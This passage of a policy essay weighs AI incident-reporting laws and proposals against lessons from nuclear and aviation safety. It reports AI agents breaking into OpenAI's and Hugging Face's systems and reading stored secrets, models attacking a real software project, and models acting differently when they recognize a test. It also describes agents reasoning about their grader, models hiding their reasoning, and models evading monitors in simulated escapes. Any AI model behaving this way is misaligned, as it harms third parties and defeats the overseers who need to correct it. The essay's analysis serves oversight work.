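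This would close the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. But the definition is narrow, and it fits the incident that had just made headlines much better than it fits the others. The false police tip compromised nobody's confidential information. The agents' first visits to the internet in May, when a report would have been most useful, apparently did not either. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, which a definition limited to outside organizations would leave out.

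### Reasons to expect better than in older industries

The officials who receive AI reports have much less to read than the nuclear regulator had before Three Mile Island or NHTSA had before the GM recall. Only a few companies train frontier models, so one competent official could read every filing on the day it arrived.

AI developers have also had many near misses before any comparable disaster. American operators had one good chance, at Davis-Besse, to learn about the misleading gauge, while the AI industry had at least nine public incidents in a few months of 2026, none of them known to have killed anyone. Several happened because a test was less isolated from the real world than its designers believed, and an analyst with all nine reports could have found that pattern in an afternoon.

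AI incidents also leave better records. A pilot reporting a close call relies on memory, whereas an AI agent leaves logs of its actions and often a written trace of its reasoning. OpenAI could date individual steps to the day, and sometimes to the second. Language models can search such records far faster than people can, so the volume of evidence is less of an obstacle than it was for the DEA.

That last advantage should be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI searched its old logs with monitoring software that it had improved after the breach, using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour. The software's success in finding that behaviour is little evidence of whether it would have recognized it in May. The search benefited from hindsight, and the next failure may look different.

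### Reasons to expect worse

AI develops faster than any reporting schedule adopted so far can track. Illinois's first yearly audits will examine models that do not exist yet. OpenAI began the training runs for its new research models in May and June, and the model mainly responsible for the break-in was inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. Even a quarterly summary covering April to June could have arrived while the break-in was under way.

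Much of the danger also arises before release. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company deploys a model, but giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or testing doesn't count as deployment. OpenAI never planned to deploy the model that did most of the damage, so no report would have been due. The confidential summaries of internal use might have covered the model, but only if OpenAI had already assessed the risk as potentially catastrophic.

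An AI model, unlike a reactor valve, may behave differently when it is being inspected. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project. Newer models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. The improvement may be real, or the models may have behaved well because they recognized the test. OpenAI also found agents reasoning about how the software that graded their test worked. A developer can report such results honestly and still mislead readers about what the model will do in ordinary use.

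Investigators may also soon lose some of their best evidence. The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated escapes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. OpenAI's reconstruction of the July events relied heavily on written reasoning. If that record becomes less complete, developers will find it harder to learn of hazards, and disclosure laws cannot make them report hazards they don't know about.

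The pace of change and the focus on released models are the easier of these problems to fix, because legislators can shorten deadlines and extend the law to models in training. The harder problem is that models may behave differently when nobody is testing them, which legislation cannot prevent.

### Proposals and their main objections

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations. Two would extend reporting laws to near misses and to models in training, testing and internal use. Serious cases should be investigated independently, developers should preserve specified data, and it should be easier to trace an agent to its owner. (Hugging Face's announcement came five days before the public learned whose agents had broken in.) Pilot schemes might give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Developers should also have to plan how to fix what failed, and someone should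 check that they fixed it and share the lessons with competitors.

These recommendations fit the record well. Babcock and Wilcox drew the right lesson from Davis-Besse but never sent it to other plants, and the last recommendation addresses that failure.

The main objection to reporting near misses is that the reports could overwhelm the recipients. Suppose a company runs a million agent tests a month. If one test in 10,000 counts as a near miss, it files 100 reports a month, but a looser definition that counts one in 100 would raise that to 10,000. The nuclear regulator's precursor programme can rank its events because it has decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail. Nobody has comparable data on AI safeguards. A cruder scale could rank events by whether an agent left its test environment, reached somebody else's system and changed anything there.

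Legal protection is also contentious. Hoefer notes that a candid report records what a company knew and when, which is the evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. Without protection, lawyers will edit the reports until they are legally safe but uninformative, while too much protection could let a careless company escape liability by confessing promptly. NASA's limited immunity for people who report close calls is a sensible model, but it covers individual pilots and mechanics, not corporations, which can plan their disclosures to limit liability.

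*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), starts from SB 53. Policymakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait. The report proposes letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it. It counts how to sort incident reports among the choices California must get right at the start.

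The objection to this approach is that trust starts immediately and verification comes later. Singer and his co-authors acknowledge that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The FAA also trusted Boeing first, letting it approve much of its own work on the 737 MAX.

Verification needs people who understand the technology, and they are scarce. According to the Carnegie report, one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports.
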